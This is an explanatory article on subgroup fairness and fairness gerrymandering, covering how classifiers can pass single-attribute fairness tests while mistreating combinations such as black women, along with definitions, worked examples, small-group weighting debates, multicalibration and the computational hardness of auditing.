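# Subgroup fairness and fairness gerrymandering: why an audit needs the attributes that define the subgroup

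## How a classifier can be fair to each group and unfair to their combinations

Subgroup fairness is a standard for judging automated decisions about people, such as who gets an interview or sees a job advertisement online. People who check such systems for discrimination usually compare women with men and, separately, one racial group with another. A system can pass both comparisons and still reject every black woman who applies. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this failure fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They proposed requiring equal treatment for a very large collection of subgroups, each defined by a combination or other function of attributes such as race and gender.

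### Classifiers, labels and protected attributes

A classifier is a rule that gives each person a yes or no decision. Most classifiers in this literature come from machine learning, in which a training program uses records of past cases to look for the rule that best reproduces their outcomes. The rule's inputs, called features, are recorded facts about a person, such as years of experience, postcode or last job title. The label is the true answer the classifier has to predict, such as whether an applicant can do the job. It is not yet known for new applicants, and the labels recorded for past applicants may be wrong.

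A protected attribute is a feature, such as race or gender, used to define the protected groups. Kearns and colleagues divide each person's record into protected attributes, other features and the label. The auditor, the person or program that searches for unfairness, sees the protected attributes, the label and the classifier's decision. The auditor does not need to see the other features or know that they exist. For example, a credit scoring company may have bought consumer data that it keeps private.

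### Three ways to count

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, 60 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified, and a classifier picks 60 people for interview.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Interviews | 30 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Interviews among the unqualified | 12 | 6 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Interviews among the qualified | 18 | 24 |

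Statistical parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups. It holds here because 30% of the women and 30% of the men get an interview. The test doesn't use the label, so it doesn't matter which women and men the classifier picked.

The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label who get a positive decision. It is 30% for women (12 of 40 unqualified women) and 10% for men (6 of 60 unqualified men). A positive decision is not always favorable. In one dataset that Kearns and colleagues use, it is a prediction that a US community has a high rate of violent crime, so a false positive wrongly labels a community as violent.

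Conditional parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups among people with the same qualification. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, adopt it as a general form that covers many of the popular group tests. In symbols, if x is the decision, a and a′ are two values of the protected attribute and z is the qualification, the requirement is

Pr[x | a, z] = Pr[x | a′, z]

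for every value of z. The classifier in the table fails badly, because a qualified woman has a 30% chance of an interview and a qualified man a 60% chance. Equality of false positive rates is the same requirement applied only to people whose label is negative.

### Averages over groups and treatment of persons

All three counts are statistical notions of fairness, which require a chosen rate to be roughly equal across chosen groups. They are practical because anyone who has the decisions, the group memberships and, where needed, the labels can compute them without first making assumptions about the population. But they constrain only averages. In a follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) concede that such definitions "promise essentially nothing about how an individual person will be treated".

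*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already collected cases in which statistical parity holds and the outcome is plainly unfair. A firm can interview enough minority candidates to satisfy parity, deliberately leave out the best of them, and later cite the poor showing of those it interviewed as a reason to stop trying. The interview table above fits that pattern. Another case, subset targeting, comes close to gerrymandering. Parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, so an advertiser can satisfy parity for the group while choosing which of its members see an advertisement.

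What Dwork and colleagues offered in place of group averages was individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar decisions. Their classifier may use chance, so that each person x has a probability p(x) of a yes. A distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 expresses how different two people are for the purposes of the task. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

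|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other must have at least a 65% chance. If the distance is 0, their chances must be identical, whatever their race or gender. This gives a person specific grounds for complaint, which a group average does not.

Supplying the distance d is difficult. For hiring, someone has to decide how many years of experience make up for a missing degree, and do so for every pair of applicants. Dwork and colleagues counted justifying the distance among the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. The method in Kim, Reingold and Rothblum's *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of distances, but it gives a weaker guarantee, that similar subpopulations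 get similar treatment.

Individual fairness also does not guarantee similar outcomes across groups. Dwork and colleagues give a loan example in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population and the distance between people is based on something like credit score. Nine tenths of the minority fall into a low-score cluster, together with an equal number of other people. A lender who offers worse terms to that whole cluster treats similar people alike, but gives those terms to nine in ten of the minority and only one in ten of everyone else. The inequality above cannot determine whether this is acceptable, because that depends on one's view of credit scores.

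Kearns and colleagues wanted a definition between group fairness and individual fairness. They still compare statistics across groups, which doesn't require a measure of how similar two people are, but they compare far more groups than the usual handful. They show why this is needed with an example small enough to check by hand.

### The four-cell example

Take a population in which race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts black men and white women and nobody else. With 400 people the acceptances come out like this:

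| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Black and white together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An auditor who compares men with women finds that the classifier accepts 50% of each group, and a comparison by race gives the same result. Yet the classifier accepts every black man and white woman and rejects every black woman and white man, which is the largest possible violation of statistical parity.

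Accounting for whether people are qualified does not reveal the problem either. Suppose half the people in each cell are qualified. The classifier then accepts all 50 unqualified black men and none of the 50 unqualified white men, so the false positive rate for men is 50 of 100. The rate is the same for women and for each race. The true positive rate is also 50 of 100 for each of these groups. The classifier therefore passes all three tests when they are applied to one attribute at a time.

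If black men, black women, white men and white women are accepted at rates a, b, c and d, then in an evenly split population like this one, parity by race requires a + b = c + d, and parity by gender requires a + c = b + d. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b − c = c − b, so b = c and therefore a = d. Both tests are met only if black men have the same rate as white women, and black women the same rate as white men, but the tests put no limit on the gap between those two pairs. Kearns and colleagues chose the extreme, 100% against 0%, but 60% against 40% also passes, and a gap of that size is easier to imagine in a working system. Conversely, if all four subgroups have the same rate, every group made by combining them has that rate too.

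With two yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can check each of the four combinations. Each additional attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes produce 1,024, many of which will contain very few people in a dataset of ordinary size.

### The borrowed word, and the question of intent

NPR's *Elbridge who?* (2026) defines gerrymandering as the manipulation of voting-district boundaries to give a party or group an unfair electoral advantage. The word dates from 1812, when Elbridge Gerry, the governor of Massachusetts, signed a redistricting law that favoured his own party. According to the Library of Congress' *Elbridge Gerry and the Monstrous Gerrymander* (2017), the new map concentrated the votes of the rival Federalists in a few districts, and Gerry's side won 29 seats to 11. One district was so oddly shaped that a newspaper drew it as a monster and combined the governor's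 name with "salamander". The word suits its borrowed use in computer science because the choice of groups to compare can change the result of a fairness test even when every decision stays the same, just as redrawing districts can change who wins when every vote stays the same.

Fairness gerrymandering can be inadvertent, as Kearns and colleagues stress, whereas Gerry's party drew its map on purpose. A training program under a fairness constraint searches the rules that satisfy the constraint for the one with the fewest errors. If the constraint mentions only men, women, black people and white people, a rule that is harsh to black women and correspondingly lenient to white women satisfies it. The program will return that rule if it makes the fewest errors on the training records.

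In a follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues found evidence that classifiers trained on real data can be fair to each group but unfair to their combinations. They trained classifiers on four datasets of between 396 and 2,053 records, requiring equal false positive rates across the groups defined by each protected attribute separately, and then searched for mistreated subgroups. On three of the datasets, these classifiers treated subgroups much less fairly than classifiers trained to be fair to subgroups. On the fourth, which concerned law students and the bar exam, the single-attribute constraints protected subgroups almost as well. Four small datasets cannot show how common the problem is, but they show that it can arise unintentionally.

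Bar exam data can also mislead an auditor who looks at gender alone. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, examined a classifier that predicts who passed, and computed its false negative rate, the share of passing candidates it predicted would fail. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, which suggests that women fare better, but it was 3.9% for black women and 1.5% for white men. This case is milder than the four-cell example, because a comparison by race would have revealed a disparity (2.6% for nonwhite candidates, 1.0% for white ones), and black men had the highest rate, 6.5%.

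Lawyers had met the problem decades earlier. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the article that introduced the idea of intersectionality, discussed a suit by five black women against General Motors, which had hired no black women before 1964. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before then, and it refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim. Crenshaw added that white men, whose cell in the table is also empty, would be no better placed if they had to argue race and sex separately.

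### When the column is missing

The court and the auditor in these examples could have examined the combination of race and gender because both attributes had been recorded. If the gender column were deleted from the records of the 400 people, the auditor could still count 100 acceptances among the 200 black applicants and 100 among the 200 white applicants. But unless some other feature revealed gender, the auditor could not discover from those records that all the rejected black applicants are women.

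Auditors often have data on race and gender, but other attributes are normally missing. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of parental status. An employer may check its decisions by race and gender and still miss unfair treatment of parents within some combination of the two, because the law may forbid it to ask who has children. Other companies competing for the same people's attention do not face that restriction, and their advertisements can crowd out the employer's, particularly on mothers' screens. Kearns and colleagues build every subgroup from the protected attributes on the auditor's list, so requiring fairness to all those subgroups may not protect people whose defining attribute nobody recorded.

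## What subgroup fairness promises, and to whom

Subgroup fairness limits how much a classifier's treatment of any subgroup may differ from its treatment of the whole population. Kearns and colleagues write x for a person's protected attributes, x′ for the other features and y for the label. A subgroup is a function g that takes x and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For example, g might return 1 only when x records a person as black and female. The group class G is the set of all functions g to which the fairness requirement applies. Because g takes only x as input, a feature in x′, such as a postcode, cannot define a subgroup even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

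### Share, gap and limit

The statistical parity version uses two numbers for each subgroup. The share α is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. The gap β is the distance between the classifier's overall rate of positive decisions and its rate within the subgroup. If D is the decision, with 1 for yes, then

α = Pr[g(x) = 1]

β = | Pr[D = 1] − Pr[D = 1 | g(x) = 1] |

and the classifier satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ if

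α × β ≤ γ for every g in G.

A subgroup that breaks this limit is an unfairness certificate, since anyone can check the violation by computing its two numbers.

In the four-cell example, where the classifier accepts only black men and white women, black women have a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5, so their score α × β is 0.125. Women as a whole score 0.5 × 0 = 0, and so do men and each race. The classifier therefore passes even at γ = 0 if G contains only these four broad groups, but fails for every γ below 0.125 if G also contains their combinations. Black men also score 0.125, because β is the absolute size of the gap, so favorable treatment counts as a violation just as unfavorable treatment does.

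In the population of 400, a score of 0.125 means that 50 more black women would need a positive decision to reach the overall rate. The limit γ therefore caps the number of missing or surplus positive decisions in any subgroup, as a fraction of the whole population. The highest possible score is 0.25, which occurs when a classifier accepts one half of the population and rejects the other. A limit of 0.05 is therefore less strict than it may look, because it allows a fifth of that maximum.

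The false positive version applies the same test to people whose true label is negative:

α = Pr[g(x) = 1, y = 0]

β = | Pr[D = 1 | y = 0] − Pr[D = 1 | g(x) = 1, y = 0] |

In the earlier interview example, 40 of the 200 applicants were unqualified women, so α is 0.2 for women. The classifier interviewed 30% of them and 18% of all unqualified applicants, so the gap β is 0.12 and the score is 0.024. For men, α is 0.3 and β is 0.08, which also gives a score of 0.024. A group and its complement always have equal scores because the number of extra interviews one gets, relative to the overall rate, equals the number the other is short.

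### Which groups belong in G

The simplest rich choice for G is the set of all conjunctions, such as "black and female" or "female, disabled and over 40". Kearns and colleagues also use linear threshold functions, which assign each attribute a weight and define a group as everyone whose weighted total passes a cutoff.

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations, but 59,048 groups if a conjunction may leave some attributes open. If G contains only the full combinations, a classifier can pass on every one of them and still be unfair to a broader group. Suppose gender is one of the ten attributes, people are spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations, and a classifier accepts every man and no woman. Each combination holds about 0.1% of the population and has a gap of 0.5, so it scores about 0.0005 and passes almost any limit. Women as a group score 0.25, the maximum. Lee, Jeong and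 colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, found the same weakness when they adapted the definition to clustering, the sorting of records into similar sets, so they added the broad groups to their constraint.

However, G cannot contain every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes false positive errors would then be unfair to some group. In the set of people it misclassifies, for example, every unqualified member received a yes, so their false positive rate is 100%. Statistical parity has the same problem with the set of everyone who received a no. Kearns and colleagues compare such complaints to overfitting, the error of treating accidents of one dataset as regularities. The complaints are based on decisions already made and don't predict how the next thousand applicants will fare.

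Restricting G avoids this problem if the collection is not too flexible. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people that the collection can divide in every possible way. Groups of the form "older than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can include or exclude any one person, but no t includes a 30-year-old and excludes a 50-year-old. A finite collection of M groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ M, so the 59,048 conjunctions above have at most 15. The collection of all possible sets of people has an infinite VC dimension, because it can divide any number of people in every way.

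Kearns and colleagues prove that if G and the class H from which the classifier comes both have a bounded VC dimension, then scores computed on a random sample of m people are close to the true scores for the population. With high probability the error is at most about

√( (VC(H) + VC(G)) / m )

for every subgroup in G at once, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many records halve the error. The guarantee assumes that the sample comes from the population that the classifier will judge. A sample of last year's applicants may not qualify if a different kind of person applies this year.

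### How small groups fare

The factor α allows larger gaps for smaller groups. If the overall acceptance rate is 50% and a classifier rejects every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population, the group scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A group ten times as large gets the same score from a gap of only five percentage points. An auditor with a limit of 0.01 would pass both, even though the rejected group would have a million members in a country of 50 million.

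Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, illustrate the effect with a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The rates stay fixed while the minority's size varies:

| Minority's share of the population | Majority's acceptance rate | Minority's acceptance rate | Score α × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 0.175 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.063 |
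| 1% | 80% | 10% | 0.007 |

A member of the minority is equally badly off in every row.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lets an auditor ignore sufficiently small groups, but consider this necessary for statistical estimation. Without the weight α, the smallest groups would determine the result. A subgroup with one member has an acceptance rate of 0% or 100%, so at an overall rate of 50% its gap is 50 points, however fair the classifier is. Lee and colleagues keep the weight for this reason. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) instead uses a cutoff, enforcing fairness only on subgroups with enough people in the sample.

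Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors quickly run short of data on each group as they add attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 combinations, even without age. A dataset of 10,000 people would hold an average of about four people per combination, and Himmelreich and colleagues regard a rate computed from so few as meaningless.

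Kearns and colleagues partly answer this. The number of people needed to estimate quantities for all 2^d combinations of d attributes grows only in proportion to d. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate, for each combination, the fraction of the whole population that belongs to it and gets a yes. With ten attributes, there are 1,024 such fractions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a sample of about 53,000 people is enough to estimate them all to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that none is further off. With 20 attributes, there are about a million fractions, and about 88,000 people are enough.

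The reply is correct, but it concerns the weighted score rather than the gap. An auditor can use the whole sample to estimate a fraction of the population, but only a group's own members to estimate its acceptance rate. If a group has only four records in the sample, the auditor can be confident that the group is tiny and its score is therefore close to 0, but can't tell whether the classifier accepts 20% or 80% of such people. Kearns and colleagues have a reliable estimate of the weighted score, but that score hardly depends on how the classifier treats the smallest groups.

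Himmelreich and colleagues also object on moral grounds. They propose "minimal justice", which requires that the standard of fairness not be lower for some groups than for others. Weighting by size lowers it for small groups, and disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data. It can also reward an organisation for keeping them underrepresented. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the records. The score is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, which passes a limit of 0.01. If the organisation collects more records from the group and its share rises to 2%, the score becomes 0.014 and the same model fails. An auditor could remove this incentive by taking α from a census, but groups that really are small would still get a low weight.

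### Definitions that protect small groups

Foulds and colleagues drop the weight and compare groups with each other. Their measure, differential fairness, requires for every pair of full combinations s and s′, and for each decision d, that

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[D = d | s] / Pr[D = d | s′] ≤ e^ε.

If ε is 0, all combinations have equal rates. The idea comes from the 80% rule, a US federal guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates of a favorable outcome as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22. The classifier in the table above has a ratio of 8 and an ε of 2.08 in every row, because the calculation does not depend on the minority's size.

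Protecting every combination also protects broader groups. The rate for women is an average of the rates for black women, white women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. If no two combinations differ by more than the allowed ratio, women and men cannot either. An auditor who uses differential fairness can therefore check the 1,024 full combinations and skip the other 58,024 groups.

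The choice of definition made a large difference when Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers on the COMPAS data, which records criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. An ordinary classifier had a worst subgroup score of 0.062, and its largest ratio between two combinations was about 2.5. Training for subgroup fairness cut the score to 0.017 but lowered the ratio only to about 2.3. Training for differential fairness cut the score to 0.015 and the ratio to 1.2. These two classifiers were 69.0% and 68.6% accurate, compared with 70.0% for the ordinary one. On a larger set of census records, training for differential fairness reduced accuracy more, and the largest ratio was still about 5.

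Differential fairness lacks the guarantee beyond the sample that comes with the weight α. Foulds and colleagues prove a substitute, but its strength depends on how many records each group has, so it is weakest for the small groups that the measure is meant to help.

Ghosh and colleagues divide the lowest rate among all subgroups by the highest. For the bar exam classifier described earlier, the false negative rate was 0.24% for Asian women and 6.5% for black men, a ratio of 0.036, where 1 would be ideal. Such ratios are very sensitive to small changes when rates are close to zero, and a few cases in a small group can change them a lot.

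Comparing groups has another drawback, because an organisation can close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. *M²FGB* (2025), a training method, is therefore designed to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Himmelreich and colleagues likewise ask whether a model works well enough for each group, regardless of how well it works for the others. They suggest two tests. An "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes the opposite. If a model is right for 12 of the 20 people in a group, their formula gives a plausible range of 42% to 78% for its true accuracy on such people. The optimist would accept a claim of 78%, and the pessimist only one of 42%. With 2,000 people and the same observed accuracy, the range shrinks to between 58% and 62%. The pessimist's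 test gives an organisation a reason to collect data on small groups, which seems the better incentive, but it may also make it impossible to certify a model with many tiny groups.

### Multicalibration

At about the same time as Kearns and colleagues, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a different requirement in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*: a predictor should be calibrated on every group in a similarly rich collection. A predictor gives each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It is calibrated on a group if its probabilities match the outcomes in that group. For example, among members given a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% should repay.

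A lender's predictions can be calibrated on one large group and still be unfair to some of its members. If 40% of the applicants from a poor community would repay, the lender can give every one of them a 40% probability of repaying. That prediction is right on average, but it hurts the applicants who were almost certain to repay. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration on every group in a large collection. If one of those groups is the community members with five years in the same job, and 80% of them would repay, the lender can no longer give them all 40%.

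The collection contains "computationally identifiable" groups, which means a computation of limited complexity can decide from a person's data whether they belong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention conjunctions of four attributes and decision trees of limited depth. Permitting richer computations extends the demand to more groups. Groups must also make up a minimum share of the population, so the smallest are again unprotected. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) makes this criticism of both subgroup fairness and the calibration notions, and adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

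Multicalibration and subgroup fairness can conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if anything above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, the false positive rate is 100% in the rainy city and 0% in the dry one. Equalizing these rates would make the forecasts worse. Multicalibration requires almost no loss of accuracy, because perfectly accurate probabilities are calibrated on every group.

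Accuracy may not be enough if past discrimination shaped the data. If discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, an accurate predictor will predict that its members are less likely to repay, and a lender who relies on it will reject more of them. Foulds and colleagues regard multicalibration as the weaker standard for this reason. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that multicalibration does not address unfair data and that some situations call for preferential treatment.

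Their collection is broader than G in one respect, because its groups may depend on anything in a person's record, including features nobody has labelled as protected, such as time in a job. But membership must still be computable from the record. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that the recorded attributes may be "too limited to identify the qualified members" of a group. In the extreme case, where the lender records only whether an applicant belongs to the community, the best possible prediction is 40% for everyone in it. They also define a person's true probability relative to the information available to the algorithm, so two people with identical records have the same true probability even if their lives are very different.

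### Who decides what is on the list

A rule that Facebook once applied shows what happens to groups that fall outside a list of protected attributes. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), a ProPublica investigation, drew on internal documents used to train the company's content reviewers. Under the rules it described, reviewers deleted attacks on groups defined by race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, or serious disability or disease. A group defined by a combination of attributes was protected only if all of them were on the list. One training slide asked which of three groups the rule protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men, because age and driving were not on the list.

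Kearns and colleagues cite the rule as a real case of a group class made up of conjunctions. Their own definition has the same limit, since it covers only groups defined by the attributes in x. Suppose half the people in every combination of race and gender are over 40, and a classifier accepts everyone up to 40 and rejects everyone older. Each combination then has an acceptance rate of 50%, and every group formed from race and gender scores exactly 0. People over 40 would score 0.25, the worst possible result, but they are not in G unless x includes age. Neither a smaller γ nor a more complex class of functions of race and gender would help them.

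Someone therefore has to choose the attributes, sometimes for casual reasons. A person familiar with Facebook's decision told ProPublica that the company left such subsets unprotected because some, like female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that rules that treat all races and genders alike "protect the people who least need it". The same objection applies to β, which protects white men as much as black women.

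The list has since changed. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which now governs Facebook, counts age as a protected characteristic when a post mentions it together with another one, and gives some protection to occupation in the same circumstances. Black children are therefore now covered. The policy still doesn't list parental status, but Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* policy, which applies to advertisements, includes "family status".

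Legislatures also list protected grounds, but an auditor may not have data on all of them. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a protected ground, which is a category in law, from the attribute that represents it in data, which "may be absent, inferred or proxied". Sexual orientation, for example, is a protected ground in EU law, but an employer may never have recorded it. The paper also notes that neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias, which leaves the choice of metric to the companies that build the systems, to standards bodies and ultimately to the interpretation of discrimination law.

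## How an auditor finds a mistreated subgroup and how training uses the result

An auditor who has ten yes-or-no attributes can compute the score α × β for each of the 59,048 conjunctions. Each further attribute roughly triples the number of conjunctions, so 40 attributes give about 12 billion billion. Kearns and colleagues therefore search for a mistreated subgroup instead of scoring every conjunction. They proved that finding one is essentially the same task as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes, which ordinary machine learning programs can attempt. They also built a training method that repeats this search after every change to the classifier.

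### What the auditor receives

For each person in a random sample, the auditor sees the protected attributes x, the true label y and the decision, but not the other features x′. The auditor therefore can't tell whether a rejection resulted from a postcode or a credit history, but the score doesn't depend on the reason. An audit of false positive rates keeps only people whose true label is negative, then proceeds like an audit of statistical parity.

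Kearns and colleagues define a successful audit with two limits, γ and a slightly lower γ′. If some group in G scores above γ, the auditor must, with high probability, name a group that scores at least γ′. If no group scores above γ′, the auditor must declare the classifier fair. The audit must also be fast, which in computer science usually means it runs in polynomial time. Its running time may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, but not exponentially, as the list of conjunctions does.

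Some auditors can submit invented applicants and observe the decisions, rather than only read a sample. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), an auditor who chooses the queries sometimes needs less information than someone reconstructing the whole classifier. For example, if two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision, the auditor doesn't need to know whether it was yes or no.

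### Unfairness as predictability

Suppose a classifier approves half of all applicants. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant can guess the decision correctly half the time. If knowing that the applicant belongs to some group improves the guess, the classifier must approve that group at a different rate from everyone else.

The size of the improvement follows from the score. Take a group with share α that the classifier accepts at a rate of 1/2 + β, and guess yes for its members and no for everyone else. Among the members, this guess gains αβ over a coin toss, as a fraction of the whole population. Since the overall rate is 1/2, the surplus of acceptances inside the group equals the shortage outside it, so guessing no for everyone else gains another αβ. The accuracy is therefore

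1/2 + 2αβ.

If the classifier accepts the group less often than average, the opposite guess has the same accuracy. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) derives this as a special case of an exact formula that holds for any acceptance rate. Kearns and colleagues had proved a lower bound of 1/2 + αβ, which was enough for their purposes.

In the four-cell example, where the classifier accepts only black men and white women, black women have a score of 0.125. The formula gives an accuracy of 75% for the guess "yes, unless the person is a black woman". Counting the 400 people confirms this, since the guess is right for the 100 black men, the 100 white women and the 100 black women, and wrong for the 100 white men. A guess based on race alone or gender alone is right for 200 of the 400, which is no better than chance, so an audit of one attribute at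 a time finds nothing.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a rule based on the protected attributes predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 1/2 + m. Part of the margin m comes from the people for whom the rule predicts yes and the rest from those for whom it predicts no, so at least one of these groups contributes m/2 or more. That contribution equals the group's share of the population times the gap between its rate and the overall rate, so the auditor has found a group with a score of at least m/2.

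In the example, m is 0.25. The rule predicts yes for 300 people, and the classifier accepts two thirds of them, so their score is 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125. The other 100 people, the black women, also score 0.125. Both scores are exactly m/2.

Accuracy in predicting the classifier's decisions is a poor guide to mistreated subgroups when the classifier accepts far fewer or far more than half of the people. Suppose it accepts 100 of 1,000 applicants, including 30 of the 100 members of some group. The group's score is its share of applicants times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, or 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Predicting acceptance for members and rejection for everyone else is right 860 times, but predicting rejection for everyone is right 900 times, so the more accurate prediction ignores the group.

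The remedy is to give accepted and rejected applicants equal total weight. The guess based on the group is right for 30% of the accepted and 92% of the rejected, an average of 61%, while guessing no for everybody averages 50%. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that this adjustment works in general. The group with the highest score is also the one whose share differs most between the accepted and the rejected. In this example, that group makes up 30% of the accepted and 7.8% of the rejected. Multiplying the difference by the overall acceptance and rejection rates, 0.1 and 0.9, gives the score of 0.02.

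### Why no fast audit works on every dataset

Agnostic learning means finding the most accurate rule in a given class without assuming that any rule in the class fits the data well. Weak agnostic learning requires only a rule that does better than a coin toss, provided the class contains one. If some rule in the class has an error of at most 1/2 − ε, the program must find one with an error of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. Kearns and colleagues prove that, for classifiers that accept half the population, a fast weak agnostic learner for G can serve as a fast auditor for G, and vice versa. Each conversion weakens the result by about a factor of two.

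Because of this equivalence, a fast auditor that worked for every classifier could also solve learning problems unrelated to fairness. Its user would present the answers to be predicted as if they were a classifier's decisions, ask for a mistreated group, and use membership in that group as the prediction. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast program can solve all such problems, even when the rules are as simple as conjunctions or linear threshold functions. Under the same assumptions, no fast auditor can handle every dataset.

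The four-cell example shows part of why finding a mistreated subgroup is hard. Race and gender each show no gap on their own, so an auditor who wants to start with the attribute that has the largest gap and then add others has no basis for choosing the first one.

A moderate-sized sample is enough to estimate the scores, but finding the highest one may take an unreasonable amount of computing time. Earlier research had shown that training a classifier under a fairness constraint can be intractable, and Kearns and colleagues showed that checking a finished classifier can be intractable too.

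These worst-case results show that some datasets defeat any fast auditor, but not whether the datasets employers or lenders have are among them. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks lack guarantees on hard learning problems, yet often predict well in practice. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a program that predicts the decisions well on one dataset also audits the classifier on that dataset.

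An auditor can trust such a program more when it names a mistreated group than when it names none. A named group is an unfairness certificate, which anyone can check. If the program names no group, the classifier may be fair, or the program may have missed a group that is mistreated.

### Audits of particular kinds of data

Hsu and colleagues studied whether an auditor could get a guarantee by assuming that the protected attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction). They considered groups defined by linear threshold functions.

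The original equivalence between auditing and learning relied on weak learning. The usual way to strengthen a weak learner is to reweight the records, but the reweighted data may no longer be Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues instead fix the size of the group. Among groups of one size, the exact formula makes the gap a linear function of prediction accuracy, so the most and least accurate predictors define the groups with the most extreme treatment. The auditor repeats the search for a series of sizes and keeps the worst group.

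When the cutoff is at the average, so that each group contains exactly half the population, this produces a polynomial-time audit that is guaranteed, for any fixed tolerance, to find a group whose gap is within that tolerance of the largest. The exponent rises as the tolerance shrinks, so a precise audit with many attributes may still take too long. Hsu and colleagues prove that when the cutoff can be anywhere, no polynomial-time audit can guarantee a useful result, even on Gaussian data. The same limit applies to an audit that only checks whether a mistreated group exists.

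The proof uses Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. It compares two datasets. In one, the decisions alternate in narrow stripes along a secret direction in the space of attributes, so some linear group has a noticeable score. In the other, the decisions are random and every linear group scores 0. An audit that could reliably distinguish the two would also solve Learning With Errors.

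*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to groups that contain exactly half the population. Under the same kind of assumption, no polynomial-time audit can always come within about 1/√(log d) of the highest score, where d is the number of attributes. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee because that guarantee applies to a fixed tolerance, while the new result rules out a tolerance that shrinks at this rate as attributes are added.

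Little follows from either result for an employer with five or ten attributes, because race and gender don't follow a bell curve and the limits apply as the number of attributes grows without end. Hsu and colleagues regard conjunctions as the more natural groups to audit and suggest that a better guarantee might be possible for them.

With a moderate number of attributes, an auditor can also use a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program that searches for the best solution to a problem with yes-or-no choices. The solver rules out whole families of groups that cannot be worse than the worst one found so far. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, but if the solver finishes, it proves that no group in the class is worse than the one it found.

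Němeček and colleagues compared such a solver with the auditor in GerryFair, the software that Kearns and colleagues published. They drew samples of 50,000 records from five datasets based on a 2018 US census survey of California and searched for disparities in the recorded outcomes themselves. For conjunctions, the solver proved that it had found the worst group, usually within ten minutes. For linear groups, it ran out of time before proving this, but it found groups with notably higher scores than GerryFair did. GerryFair could therefore declare a classifier fair when a violation exists.

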